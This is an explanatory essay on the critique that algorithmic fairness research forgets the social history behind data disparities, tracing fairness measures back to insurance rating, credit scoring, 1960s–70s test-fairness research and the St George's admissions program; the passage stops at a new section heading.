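# Sociopolitical amnesia in algorithmic fairness research: what is lost when bias is treated as a purely technical problem

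## What does it mean to treat bias as a technical problem, and what is the objection?

Fairness in machine learning is a branch of computer science that studies how automated predictions affect different groups of people. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide whom to fund, hire, treat or detain, and the results often differ by race, sex or another characteristic that has long been used to exclude people. Most technical work in the field treats such a difference as a measurable fault. Researchers choose a quantity that should be equal across groups, compute it for a given model, and alter the system until the gap is small enough.

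Scholars in law, sociology, philosophy and computer science itself object that this procedure leaves out where the differences came from. If lenders spent decades refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, a dataset of household wealth today will reflect the effects, but a researcher will find only a gap between two groups, with no record of the refusals. The term "sociopolitical amnesia" describes how technical work on bias loses the social and political history that produced the disparities being measured. The critics' case depends on details of how people build and test these models.

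### A model that decides on loans

Suppose a bank wants to automate its decisions on personal loans. Its files on past borrowers list facts it knew when each person applied, such as income and credit history. These facts are the features, X. The bank also chooses a target, Y, for the model to predict, in this case whether a borrower repays. A past borrower's label is the recorded value of Y, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. In supervised learning, a training procedure finds a rule in these files that connects features to labels, and the bank then applies the rule to new applicants. The rule usually produces a score, R, which is an estimate of the chance of repayment. The bank approves everyone whose score is above a threshold, and Ŷ is that decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

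A protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. The bank could delete A from its files and hope that this makes the model impartial. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains why that tends to fail. Many ordinary features correlate slightly with group membership and together can predict it well, so a model without access to A can use them to arrive at much the same rule. A feature that stands in for group membership is called a proxy.

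"Proxy" can also mean an observable quantity that stands in for a construct, which is something nobody can observe directly. The bank wants to know how reliable a person is as a borrower, but it cannot observe reliability directly, so it needs a proxy such as default. Default has no single definition. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use US Federal Reserve data from 2003 that cover 174,047 people with both a credit score and a recorded outcome. In those data, the bad outcome includes being 90 days late on one account, so someone who fell that far behind during an illness and then repaid in full counts the same as someone who never paid. Because the scoring formula is proprietary, outsiders do not know what target its makers used.

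### Three measures, and how to meet them

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures, most of them variants of three. In the formulas below, P means probability, the vertical bar means "among people for whom", and a and b are two groups.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in each group, and so must applicants who would default:

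P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Calibration requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. Of the people who score r, the same share must go on to repay:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

A stricter version adds that this share must equal r itself, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay.

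An invented example shows how these measures can conflict. Groups a and b each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group a and 50 in group b would repay. Their base rates, the shares with a positive recorded outcome, are therefore 80% and 50%. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so equalised odds holds. But the bank approves 76 people in group a and 55 in group b, so demographic parity fails. The yes-or-no version of calibration also fails, because 95% of approved applicants repay in group a and 82% in group b. More generally, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove that when base rates differ and the target is a yes-or-no outcome, no two of the three measures can hold together except in degenerate cases.

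The choice affects borrowers. The textbook compares several lending rules on the Federal Reserve data, assuming that a bad loan costs the bank six times what a good one earns. When the bank sets a separate threshold for each group to maximise profit, Asian applicants who would repay are twice as likely to get a loan as Black applicants who would repay. If the bank instead equalises approval rates, the false positive rate for Black applicants is more than three times that for Asian applicants, which means many more loans to people who go on to miss payments.

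Debiasing means changing the data, the training or the decision thresholds so that a model meets a chosen measure. Before training, engineers can reweight or resample the records, as Abeba Birhane describes in an entry on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, or transform the features so that they carry no information about A. During training, they can impose the measure as a constraint and look for the most accurate rule that satisfies it. This can preserve the most accuracy, but it requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline. After training, they can adjust the model's outputs, typically by setting a different threshold for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro, presented a method of this last type and introduced equalised odds, along with a weaker requirement, equal opportunity,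 which is met when true positive rates are equal across groups.

These procedures don't require anyone to ask why 80 people in one group would repay and only 50 in the other. If the decision, the target and the group each take two values, whether a model passes depends only on eight numbers, the counts of people in each combination. Those counts could be the same whether the disparity came from a loan officer's spite or a century of unequal wages. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan acknowledge that measures of this kind "hide" the mechanisms behind a disparity.

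### Bias that begins outside the computer

Computing researchers have long known that bias has social origins. Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science discusses Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and argued that computerising banking let large institutions harden existing hierarchies. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*, which sorted bias by where it arises. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices; a loan model would acquire it from the files of a bank whose officers used to turn women away. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology, as when an application form has room for only one employer and so understates the income of people with two jobs. Emergent bias appears in use. For example, a bank might design its model around salaried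 customers and apply it years later to people on short contracts.

Technical researchers have heard that society is a source of bias, so the objection has to be about what they did with the idea. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, observes that Friedman and Nissenbaum did not necessarily address the particular forms and histories of discrimination. Their opening example was airline reservation software that favoured one company's flights. Researchers can use the term "preexisting bias" for everything that happened before they received the data without looking into any of it.

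### The objection in steps

Critics from several disciplines have contributed to the objection, and they do not all hold every part of it. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. Disparities in data come from identifiable practices. Lenders, employers, legislatures and police forces treated groups differently, and the effects show up in records of income, debt, arrest and illness.
2. Fairness methods take the data, the target and the group categories as given. They start once somebody has settled what to predict, from which records, and who belongs to which group.
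3. A system can therefore pass a fairness test while it continues the practice that produced the disparity.
4. Earlier technical efforts to define fairness did the same, including the debate over fair testing that ran from 1966 to 1976, so the omission looks like a recurring habit and not a string of individual oversights.

The claim about the origin of disparities is historical, and few people deny it in its general form. *The Power of Absence* (2024), which applies archival theory to the design of algorithms, goes much further. It traces biased datasets in areas such as hiring, healthcare and credit scoring to the legacies of capital and colonial power, and concludes that no single approach to algorithmic fairness can have its intended effect. It also points to what the records leave out. A bank has no repayment history for the people it refused, so its past decisions shape both what the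 files contain and who is missing from them.

Technical researchers have a reply to the charge that they take the target as given. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan agree that practitioners often choose targets that reflect existing injustice, and that equal error rates on a bad target do no good. But they add that this problem affects supervised learning as a whole, and that if people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to suspend its use. On this view, the bank's mistake is its choice of target, and the fault lies no more with a fairness measure applied afterwards than with an accuracy measure. The reply is sound, but it leaves open whether researchers who publish fairness results examine the target in practice.

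The objection depends mostly on the step from "takes these things as given" to "can pass while continuing the practice", which Green and Hu (2018) state most clearly in *The Myth in the Methodology*. They identify two assumptions in the field: that fairness can be defined in general as a procedure or a statistic, and that a system which satisfies the definition is fair. Their main case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled a disproportionate number of Black defendants as high risk. Northpointe, the company that owned the tool, replied that it was equally accurate across races. Because recorded reoffending rates differed between races, the tool could not have met both standards, and much of the later research dealt with this conflict.

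Green and Hu argue that this debate leaves out the history behind the higher recorded rate of reoffending among Black defendants. In their view, that rate is itself the product of long discrimination, which in recent history has included segregation, police brutality and severe underfunding of social resources. Even a perfectly accurate and calibrated score would therefore extend that history by punishing people for conditions others imposed on them. A court also couldn't determine from any such measure whether the tool's purpose is just, or whether its high error rates for both races are tolerable.

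How far this applies to other systems depends on what an institution does with a prediction. A court that uses a high score to justify a longer sentence adds to the disadvantage, but an agency that used the same score to offer housing or drug treatment would not. The loan case falls somewhere between. Refusing a loan withholds a means of building wealth from people whose families already had less of it, but a borrower who is approved and then defaults also ends up worse off. The bank therefore cannot solve the problem simply by lending more freely, and the argument against its lending rule includes no alternative rule.

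Green and Hu also argue that using a model trained on old records means assuming that old correlations will persist. If reforms reduced reoffending in communities of color, COMPAS would continue to produce scores that were too high, and the longer sentences that followed could themselves raise reoffending. Engineers can address part of this problem by retraining a model or correcting it for changed outcome rates, and Green and Hu cite research on these methods. The larger part has no technical answer. They worry that attention to single decisions will lead people to overlook systemic injustice and to regard social structures as fair "simply because we have improved one component of them".

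Hoffmann argues that the field works this way, despite being set up to fight discrimination, because it inherited its outlook from US antidiscrimination law. She draws on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that American courts had narrowed the ideas of fault and causation until a plaintiff had to isolate a blameworthy individual and a mechanical chain of cause and effect. Everything else about the plaintiff's situation fell outside the case. Hoffmann finds the same pattern in work on algorithms, where "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" takes the place of the blameworthy individual. Researchers look for the discrete source of an unfair result and treat causes they cannot trace to one as somebody else's problem or as "untouchable facts of history".

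Hoffmann finds two more inherited limits. One is the habit of considering race and sex separately and looking only at who is disadvantaged, not at how the same arrangements advantage others. The other is a focus on distributing rights, opportunities and resources, which misses harms to dignity and the ways institutions set norms. Against Hardt, Price and Srebro, she argues that equal error rates do not mean equal harm, because two groups may have the same chance of a wrongful refusal, but a person with money and time is better placed to contest it. Her comparison explains why the omission takes the form it does, but it does not establish how common the omission is, and she limits it to the United States. She also says that the limits are not impossible to overcome.

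*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 sources published between 2015 and 2021 and groups the criticisms under nine themes, including how engineers formulate problems, how racial categories are treated, the absence of affected people from design, and the use of fairness measures to avoid regulation. Weinberg also cites Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell's historical finding that work on fair testing drifted away from the practical needs of society, politics and law and towards the search for an unambiguous definition. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a later comparison of software engineering with the human sciences, found 10 articles arguing that AI fairness practices reproduce historical structures of discrimination and power.

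Weinberg's counts cover only works that presented themselves as critiques of computational fairness, so the survey can show what critics say and how widely they agree with each other, but not what share of fairness research has the faults they describe.

### Why some critics avoid the word "bias"

Part of the dispute is about the word "bias" itself. Kinjal Dave, writing for the research institute Data & Society, asks why people say "algorithmic bias" when they mean algorithmic racism or sexism. Dave traces the term through social psychology to Walter Lippmann's 1922 account of the stereotype as a distorted picture in one person's mind. "Bias" therefore suggests a flawed individual, and calling an algorithm biased directs attention to its programmers' intentions. But algorithms are deployed by institutions such as schools, businesses and governments, so Dave prefers the concept of institutional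 racism. Kwame Ture and Charles V. Hamilton coined that term in 1967 to describe how accepted institutions produce racially unequal results in their ordinary operation. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) similarly argues that people who avoid racial language when they discuss problems shaped by race lose the means to explain them.

The sociologist Mike Zajko has a different reason for wanting to replace the word "bias". In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) finds that the technical literature often conflates two meanings of the term. One is inaccuracy, such as a sample that leaves people out or a measurement that errs more for one group, which better data can fix. The other is any pattern that people find objectionable, which a system may reproduce because it is accurate. An image search for a male-dominated occupation that returns photographs of men reproduces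 the pattern accurately. Calling both things "bias" encourages people to hope that what fixes one will fix the other. Zajko prefers "inequality" because it directs attention to how advantages arise and persist, and because people then have to say what distribution they want instead.

Zajko's distinction is useful whichever word researchers use. The case for changing the vocabulary is weaker if it relies on a new word changing how they work, since a researcher can compute an inequality index as easily as a bias score and know as little about the causes. "Racism" has the advantage of naming a cause, but applying it requires evidence in each case, because a gap in loan approvals might come from an error in the bank's software.

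### Kinds of forgetting

"Amnesia" can refer to several different lapses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Most of the criticism concerns the social history behind the data. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, gives the example of a paper that modelled the effects of affirmative action in college admissions. The modellers acknowledged in their limitations section that their approach did not account for past inequity or try to correct historical forces. Birhane and colleagues call this "historyless" exploration, and they fear that others will use such work to support existing racism. The modellers knew about the history but left it outside the scope of their model. Much of what critics describe as forgetting looks like this, and it calls for a different remedy from ignorance because the researchers already know what they have left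 out.

Researchers can also forget their discipline's earlier debates about fairness, and then rediscover definitions and conflicts that a previous generation had already worked through. A person could know the history of segregation well without knowing that psychologists wrote down similar formulas in the 1960s, or could know about the formulas but not the history.

The third lapse is forgetting who collected a particular dataset, why they collected it, and what its columns recorded. Green and Hu note that many fairness papers rely on the COMPAS data that ProPublica released or on Adult, a set of income records from a public repository. A researcher can test a new debiasing method on Adult and report the result without learning how the records came to exist. *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences* (2022) treats forgetting as a feature of data work more broadly, together with "data silence"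 and invisible work. This third lapse is also the easiest to avoid. The textbook, itself a technical work, avoids it by considering what counts as a bad outcome in the Federal Reserve data.

### Incomplete, or harmful?

The objection has a moderate form and a stronger one. The moderate form is that technical work on fairness is incomplete. Green and Hu write that the procedural and statistical accounts of fairness are each necessary but not sufficient. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would accept most of this. They present fairness measures as a way to reveal problems, and warn against treating them as constraints to optimise "without further thought". They also defend the measures on practical grounds, since reporting error rates by group gives decision makers a reason to collect better data and build better models. These authors disagree little in principle, but they leave open how often ordinary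 research and products follow the principles they share.

The stronger form of the objection is that technical work does harm by legitimizing institutions that do not deserve it. Weinberg gives the example of pretrial detention in the United States, drawing on Green's argument that more accurate and efficient risk scores use up political will that might otherwise have ended cash bail. Weinberg also cites Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate student researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, who argues that academic AI ethics helped shift discussion from legal restrictions to voluntary self-regulation by companies. By Weinberg's account, Barocas does not go that far, but he does think companies have co-opted fairness research to justify collecting more data.

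This is a causal claim about politics, and it is much harder to support. A court that adopted a "fair" score and kept cash bail might have kept cash bail anyway, so supporting the claim requires knowing what legislators and judges would have done without the score. Fairness measures can also harm an institution's standing. ProPublica's case against COMPAS rested on comparing false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and that comparison made a little-known commercial product the field's best-known example of algorithmic discrimination.

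## Has fairness been turned into a technical question before?

People had complained of discrimination and received a statistical reply before the dispute over COMPAS. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) traces attempts to settle questions of fairness by calculation back to seventeenth-century England. Some of these attempts did not concern discrimination. In 1706, when England and Scotland were considering a union that would raise Scottish taxes, the English used compound interest to calculate fair compensation and agreed to pay £398,085 and 10 shillings. Ochigame argues that people keep proposing algorithms as inherently fair solutions to political conflicts, and that those affected keep organising against them.

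The closest precedents for machine learning come from institutions that sorted people by predicted risk or performance. If critics are right that fairness research repeats an old habit, these cases should follow a similar pattern: a group makes a political demand, experts or companies answer with statistics, and the demand gets lost.

### Life insurance rates by race

In the 1870s American companies began selling small life insurance policies to poor workers, mainly to cover a last illness and a burial. Agents went from house to house collecting premiums of a few cents a week. Two of the leading companies, Prudential and Metropolitan Life, at first offered Black and white customers the same terms. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) reports that in March 1881 Prudential's secretary told agents that, because of "excessive mortality", Black adults would now get a third less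 cover for the same premium and Black children would cost five cents a week to insure. Metropolitan, which had stopped insuring Black customers, took them back later that year at two-thirds of the benefits it gave white customers.

In 1884, Julius Chappelle, the only Black representative in the Massachusetts State House, introduced a bill to forbid these differences. Opponents cited death statistics. According to Ochigame, who draws on the historian Dan Bouk, Chappelle and his allies turned the debate towards the future by stressing Black Americans' potential to achieve equality. The bill passed, and several other northern states adopted similar laws over the next decade or so. Green and Hu made a point related to Chappelle's argument in 2018, when they objected to the assumption in COMPAS that old correlations will persist.

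The statistical argument continued after the vote. *A Simple Act of Justice* (Katzenstein, 2019) quotes John Tarbox, the Massachusetts insurance commissioner, who complained in 1887 that the law "forbids a proper distinction". Tarbox accepted that equal rates would be right if Black and white people lived equally long on average. Since they did not, he thought a company that charged them differently was only recognising a fact. Most insurance journals agreed. On this view, discrimination meant treating people differently when their risks were the same.

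Katzenstein calls this standard "actuarial justice" and argues that the campaigners largely shared it. They objected to race as a marker of risk, and to companies classifying people without public supervision, but not to the principle that people should pay according to their risk. The Massachusetts statute partly supports this reading. It banned racial distinctions in premiums outright, but also required companies to compare Black customers with white customers of the same age, sex, health and "prospect of longevity". Katzenstein worries that once racial justice meant equal treatment for equal risk, it became hard even to ask about correcting past wrongs.

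The laws achieved little at first. They could not force companies to seek Black customers, so most companies told their agents not to solicit them in those states, and Prudential stopped soliciting them everywhere. Bouk concludes in *The Requirements of Risk* that the victory "proved shallow". In 1896 Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, published a study that found Black mortality was nearly twice white mortality at most ages. Hoffman attributed the gap to innate racial traits, although he later tied diseases such as tuberculosis in the general population to social and environmental conditions. Metropolitan, which had returned to equal premiums in 1894, brought back separate plans in 1907.

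The companies also chose which differences in mortality to act on. Heen reports that among Metropolitan's policyholders aged 35 to 44, from 1911 to 1916, the death rate was 20% higher for Black men than for white men, and 72% higher for white men than for white women. The racial gap was much wider among younger men. But Metropolitan put Black customers on "substandard" plans and did not charge white men more than white women, a difference in treatment that accurate mortality tables could not explain by themselves.

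Metropolitan began equalising benefits in 1948, and in the early 1960s the industry adopted a mortality table that did not separate the races. Black mortality was still considerably higher, and courts and new federal laws had mostly not forced the change. Heen attributes the change to pressure from civil rights groups and to the rejection of biological theories of race after the Second World War, which made it harder for insurers to ignore what racism had done to Black people's living conditions. Mortality had also fallen for everyone, so companies could equalise rates while cutting them for all customers. Some older policies kept their original terms for decades. In 2000 the insurer American General agreed to pay $206 million in restitution, mainly to Black policyholders, some of whom were still paying up to a third more than white customers that year.

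### "Actuarial fairness" and the unisex bills

Insurers faced a new challenge in the late 1960s over redlining, the practice of drawing a line on a map around areas they considered too risky to insure. In *Supposedly ‘fair’ algorithms can perpetuate discrimination*, Ito explains that lenders required insurance, so people inside the line could not borrow to buy or repair buildings, and the area became poorer and riskier. A presidential panel documented this cycle after the riots of 1967. By the late 1970s, women's groups had joined civil rights groups in opposing the industry's classifications, and they wanted Congress to ban pricing insurance by sex.

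The industry's answer was "actuarial fairness", which Murolo (2024) defines as charging individuals premiums that reflect their inherent risk of loss. Ignoring overheads and profit, the premium is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Someone with a 2% chance of losing $10,000 pays $200, and someone with a 4% chance pays $400. An insurer could instead charge each of them $300, which is closer to the older idea of insurance as a way to share misfortune. Both schemes raise the same $600, so we cannot choose between them by arithmetic. An insurer also cannot observe one person's chance of a loss directly, so it has to use the average for a group, and somebody has to decide which groups to use.

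Ochigame, drawing on research by the historian Caley Horan, writes that insurers promoted actuarial fairness in advertisements and campaigns. They presented risk classification as objective calculation, and fairness as a technical matter too complex for activists to judge. In Ochigame's view, this strategy had effectively defeated the push for a federal "unisex" insurance law by the early 1980s. LPE Project's *The Puzzling Persistence of Gender Discrimination in Insurance* recounts that women's organisations then sued several large insurers. *Gendered Market Devices* (2024) notes that no federal statute regulated insurers' rating practices until the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which covered only health insurance. Federal law had already banned sex discrimination in employment, housing and credit in the 1960s and 1970s.

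Ito thinks the activists lost because they argued about whether particular statistics were accurate rather than whether actuarial fairness was a good principle for insurance. Some people did question the principle. The legal scholar Leah Wortham titled an article *Insurance Classification: Too Important to Be Left to the Actuaries*. At a state senate hearing in March 1983, the American Civil Liberties Union of Montana denied that the question was about actuarial tables (Montana Legislature, 1983), and Montana later passed a unisex insurance law.

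A simpler explanation for the defeat in Congress is that equal pricing would have cost some women money. Women paid more than men for annuities because they lived longer, but they often paid less for car insurance. The Heritage Foundation's *The High Cost of Unisex Insurance* estimated that some women would pay thousands of dollars more in premiums. Schlafly, in *Unisex Insurance Suffers Fatal Blow*, reports that a House committee amended the bill to allow lower car insurance rates for women, because members did not want to tell voters that equality would raise their premiums. Both sources opposed the bill, and legislators could worry about women's premiums without believing in actuarial fairness. The industry's campaign may have mattered a good deal, but the defeat alone does not prove it.

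### Credit scorecards

Lenders had long judged borrowers partly on reports of their "character", gathered in personal interviews. In the 1960s credit bureaus began to adopt statistical scoring. A scorecard assigns points to facts about an applicant and adds them up, so it is a simple version of the loan model described earlier. In the 1970s feminist and civil rights campaigns brought lending under anti-discrimination law, and lawmakers considered extending it to ban scorecards.

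Ochigame summarises research by the social scientist Martha Poon on how Fair, Isaac & Company, the main seller of scorecards, responded. By appealing to the objectivity of statistics, the company avoided the ban and established scoring as the proper way for lenders to show that they complied with the law.

This case fits Ochigame's pattern better than any other, because the company had a clear interest in having fairness defined in terms of what it sold. Applicants would not necessarily have been better off without scorecards, since the alternative was often an interview with a loan officer whose prejudices nobody recorded. A scorecard could remove some of the officer's discretion but still penalise people for having been refused credit in the past.

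### Test fairness, 1966 to 1976

The closest precedent for today's fairness research began with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that received federal money, including universities. Many of these organisations used standardised tests, and the public began to ask whether the tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) shows that over the next decade psychologists and education researchers worked out many of the definitions of fairness that computer scientists have published since 2011.

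Black organisations instead called for moratoriums on testing. In 1969 the new Association of Black Psychologists called for one on standardised tests, which it said helped to maintain and justify the denial of economic opportunity. In 1974 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) demanded one on tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing worried that alternatives such as interviews would let in more subjective bias.

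T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first formal definition of test bias in 1966. In the notation of the loan example, R is now the test score, Y is later performance, such as college grades, and A is the group. Cleary fitted a regression line, which predicts grades from scores, and called the test biased if the line for everyone was consistently too high or too low for one group. An unbiased test therefore satisfies

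E(Y | R = r, A = a) = E(Y | R = r, A = b)

where E means the average. If Y is a yes-or-no outcome, this is the formula for calibration. Because Cleary used straight lines, Hutchinson and Mitchell treat the two as equivalent only when scores and grades follow a normal distribution.

Cleary tested the definition at three state-supported colleges. She identified Black students from admissions records, an NAACP list and class photographs. She found little evidence that the SAT, the main US college admissions test, gave biased predictions of grades. Later, larger studies found that it predicted higher grades for Black students than they received. The test could still be biased against them because, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, the grades could be even more biased.

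Robert Thorndike raised a similar problem in 1971, when he warned against assuming that the measure of later performance was itself unbiased. He and others also objected that a test could pass Cleary's standard and still produce different error rates when base rates differed. Thorndike shifted attention from the test to its use, and proposed that each group's share of places should match its share of potential successes. If rₐ is the cutoff score for group a and y is the level of performance that counts as success, the ratio

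P(R ≥ rₐ | A = a) / P(Y ≥ y | A = a)

must be the same for every group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group:

P(R ≥ rₐ | Y ≥ y, A = a) = P(R ≥ r_b | Y ≥ y, A = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro called the same requirement "equal opportunity" 43 years later. Also in 1973, Robert Linn set out the reverse condition, that the same share of those selected from each group should succeed, though he did not recommend it. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added matching requirements to both conditions, covering people who fail or whom the institution rejects. The table applies these definitions to the earlier loan example, in which 80 of 100 applicants in group a and 50 of 100 in group b would repay, and the bank approves 76 and 55 applicants, respectively.

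| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Modern equivalent | Group a, group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike (1971) | Number selected, divided by number who would succeed | None in common use | 0.95, 1.10: not met |
| Cole (1973) | Share selected among those who would succeed | Equal opportunity | 90%, 90%: met |
| Linn (1973) | Share who succeed among those selected | Predictive parity | 95%, 82%: not met |
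| Petersen and Novick (1976), error rates | Cole's share, and the share rejected among those who would fail | Equalised odds | 90%, 90% and 80%, 80%: met |
| Petersen and Novick (1976), predictive values | Linn's share, and the share who would fail among those rejected | Yes-or-no version of calibration | 95%, 82% and 67%, 89%: not met |

Petersen and Novick recommended neither of their definitions. They rejected the one now called equalised odds partly because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as a mistake, and the loan example confirms this, since equalised odds holds there even though the base rates differ.

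The conflict between definitions was also known by then. In 1971 Richard Darlington restated the competing ideas as correlations, written ρ, which measure how closely two quantities move together. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Darlington asked how strongly a fair test's scores may correlate with group membership, and listed four answers:

1. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y), which restates Cleary's definition
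2. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y), which restates Thorndike's
3. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y), which means that group membership has no link to the score once performance is taken into account
4. ρ(A,R) = 0, which means that scores do not correlate with group membership at all

When all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the first definition is equivalent to calibration, the third to equalised odds and the fourth to demographic parity. If performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test score, the four definitions require correlations between group and score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 respectively, so a test that meets one definition fails the other three.

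Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are incompatible except in two special cases. Dividing ρ(A,Y) by ρ(R,Y) leaves it unchanged only if ρ(R,Y) is 1, meaning the test predicts performance perfectly, or if ρ(A,Y) is 0, meaning performance does not correlate with group membership. The same two exceptions apply to the third definition. His formulas also imply that under Cleary's definition, a test that predicts performance less well may correlate more strongly with group membership and still count as fair, while under the third definition it must correlate less strongly. Researchers proved similar results for machine learning about 45 years later, after the COMPAS dispute.

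### Why the work on testing faded

In March 1976, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an entire issue to fairness. Research on quantitative definitions then largely stopped. The definitions conflicted, and mathematics could not determine which one an employer or university should use. Novick and Petersen had come to think that the search for such definitions obscured "the fundamental problem" of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. Hutchinson and Mitchell link the loss of interest to the research's drift away from practical needs.

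In a 2001 article with Michael Zieky, Cole looked back on the period and judged that the research had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair, and "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved". She also thought that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was. The public worried about the misuse of test results, and the profession had generally not acted strongly against it.

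Some technical work continued on the narrower problem of whether individual test questions were biased. Since 1979, test designers have checked questions by comparing people of the same ability from different groups to see if they are equally likely to answer correctly. But designers usually measure ability by the score on the same test, so the check can find an unusual question and miss a bias that affects the whole test.

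Another technical answer became public policy in 1981, when the US Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank each job applicant only against people of the same ethnic group. The practice, sometimes called "race-norming", became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Although the method was effective at equalising scores, the agency had never won political agreement that scores should be equalised.

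### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its first round of admissions to save time, not to answer a complaint. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, studied how he and his colleagues screened written applications and wrote a program to imitate their screening. Franglen also hoped it would treat applicants more consistently than people did. The first round mattered because the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants without an interview and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed.

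In 1979 the program agreed with the human selectors 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. The selectors had been discriminating, so the program that matched them did too. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and being female took off three on average.

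Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, came across the program in November 1986 when he passed an office where an administrator was using it. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode* that he asked the administrator to enter one candidate first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and the 18-point increase equalled the sum of the two penalties. A higher score was worse, and the change was enough to turn an interview into a rejection. The administrator had raised the problem in 1984, but his manager had told him to keep it confidential.

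Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program "was not introducing new bias". They worried that schools without a program might be doing worse, since about 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School.

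At those schools, however, nobody could change one entry on a form and watch the score move. The program made an existing practice explicit, which gave the commission its proof. The commission then recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, since no one could monitor admissions without that information. The episode shows that turning a judgement into code can expose its history as well as conceal it. The staff who relied on the program questioned it too little, but once Collier did, it was far easier to examine than a committee would have been.

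The school itself then forgot. Collier wrote his account in 2020 after noticing that its Black History Month programmes had never mentioned the case.

### How closely the episodes repeat

The cases of insurance and credit best support Ochigame's argument. In both industries, companies that profited from classifying people offered a statistical definition of fairness while legislators were considering limits on their business. Testing supports the argument less well. Some testing researchers worked for test makers, but they did not agree on a definition that suited the industry, and several doubted that any definition could settle the question of fairness.

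They also discussed values more openly than the charge of amnesia suggests. Darlington proposed replacing "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality". His formula chose the test whose scores correlated most strongly with Y − kA, where k represented how much predictive accuracy the institution would give up to admit more people from a disadvantaged group. Anyone who used the formula had to choose k and could be asked to defend that choice. Linn wrote in 1976 that values were implicit in the statistical models and needed explicit attention. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the definitions to ethical theories, including individualism and proportional representation. Petersen and Novick warned that models of group parity could legitimize the discrimination they were meant to correct. Critics now make a very similar argument about fairness measures.

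So it was mainly later researchers who lost this history, when they published equivalent definitions without the debate that had accompanied the originals. The evidence for even this is limited. Hutchinson and Mitchell show that the formulas match, but two groups can reach the same formula independently, and a computer scientist who knew Cole's idea might still have had good reason to develop it for a new kind of system. Hutchinson and Mitchell were themselves machine learning researchers at Google, and they presented their history at one of the field's main conferences.

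Ochigame also contrasts current definitions of fairness with those of the 1970s, when supporters of actuarial fairness equated it with accurate prediction, so an insurer could answer any objection by producing better statistics. Researchers now usually define fairness separately from accuracy and expect a trade-off between the two. Under demographic parity, Prudential could not have defended its 1881 terms with even the most accurate mortality table. Calibration is much closer to the old standard. If an insurer wants a given premium to represent the same expected loss in every group, it has a reason to charge by race. Northpointe defended COMPAS on similar grounds.

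Ochigame still sees a continuity in what technical debates leave out. Insurers in the 1970s discussed how accurate their risk classes were, but not whether private companies should classify people this way. In Ochigame's view, researchers today discuss trade-offs between fairness measures but not the political struggle over legal limits on the systems themselves. The history of testing gives this view some support, because the Black psychologists asked for a moratorium on testing while the researchers produced definitions of fairness. But it would be hard to show that the definitions prevented a moratorium, since universities and employers had other reasons to keep their tests, including the fear that interviews would be worse.

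## How does past discrimination enter the records a model learns from?

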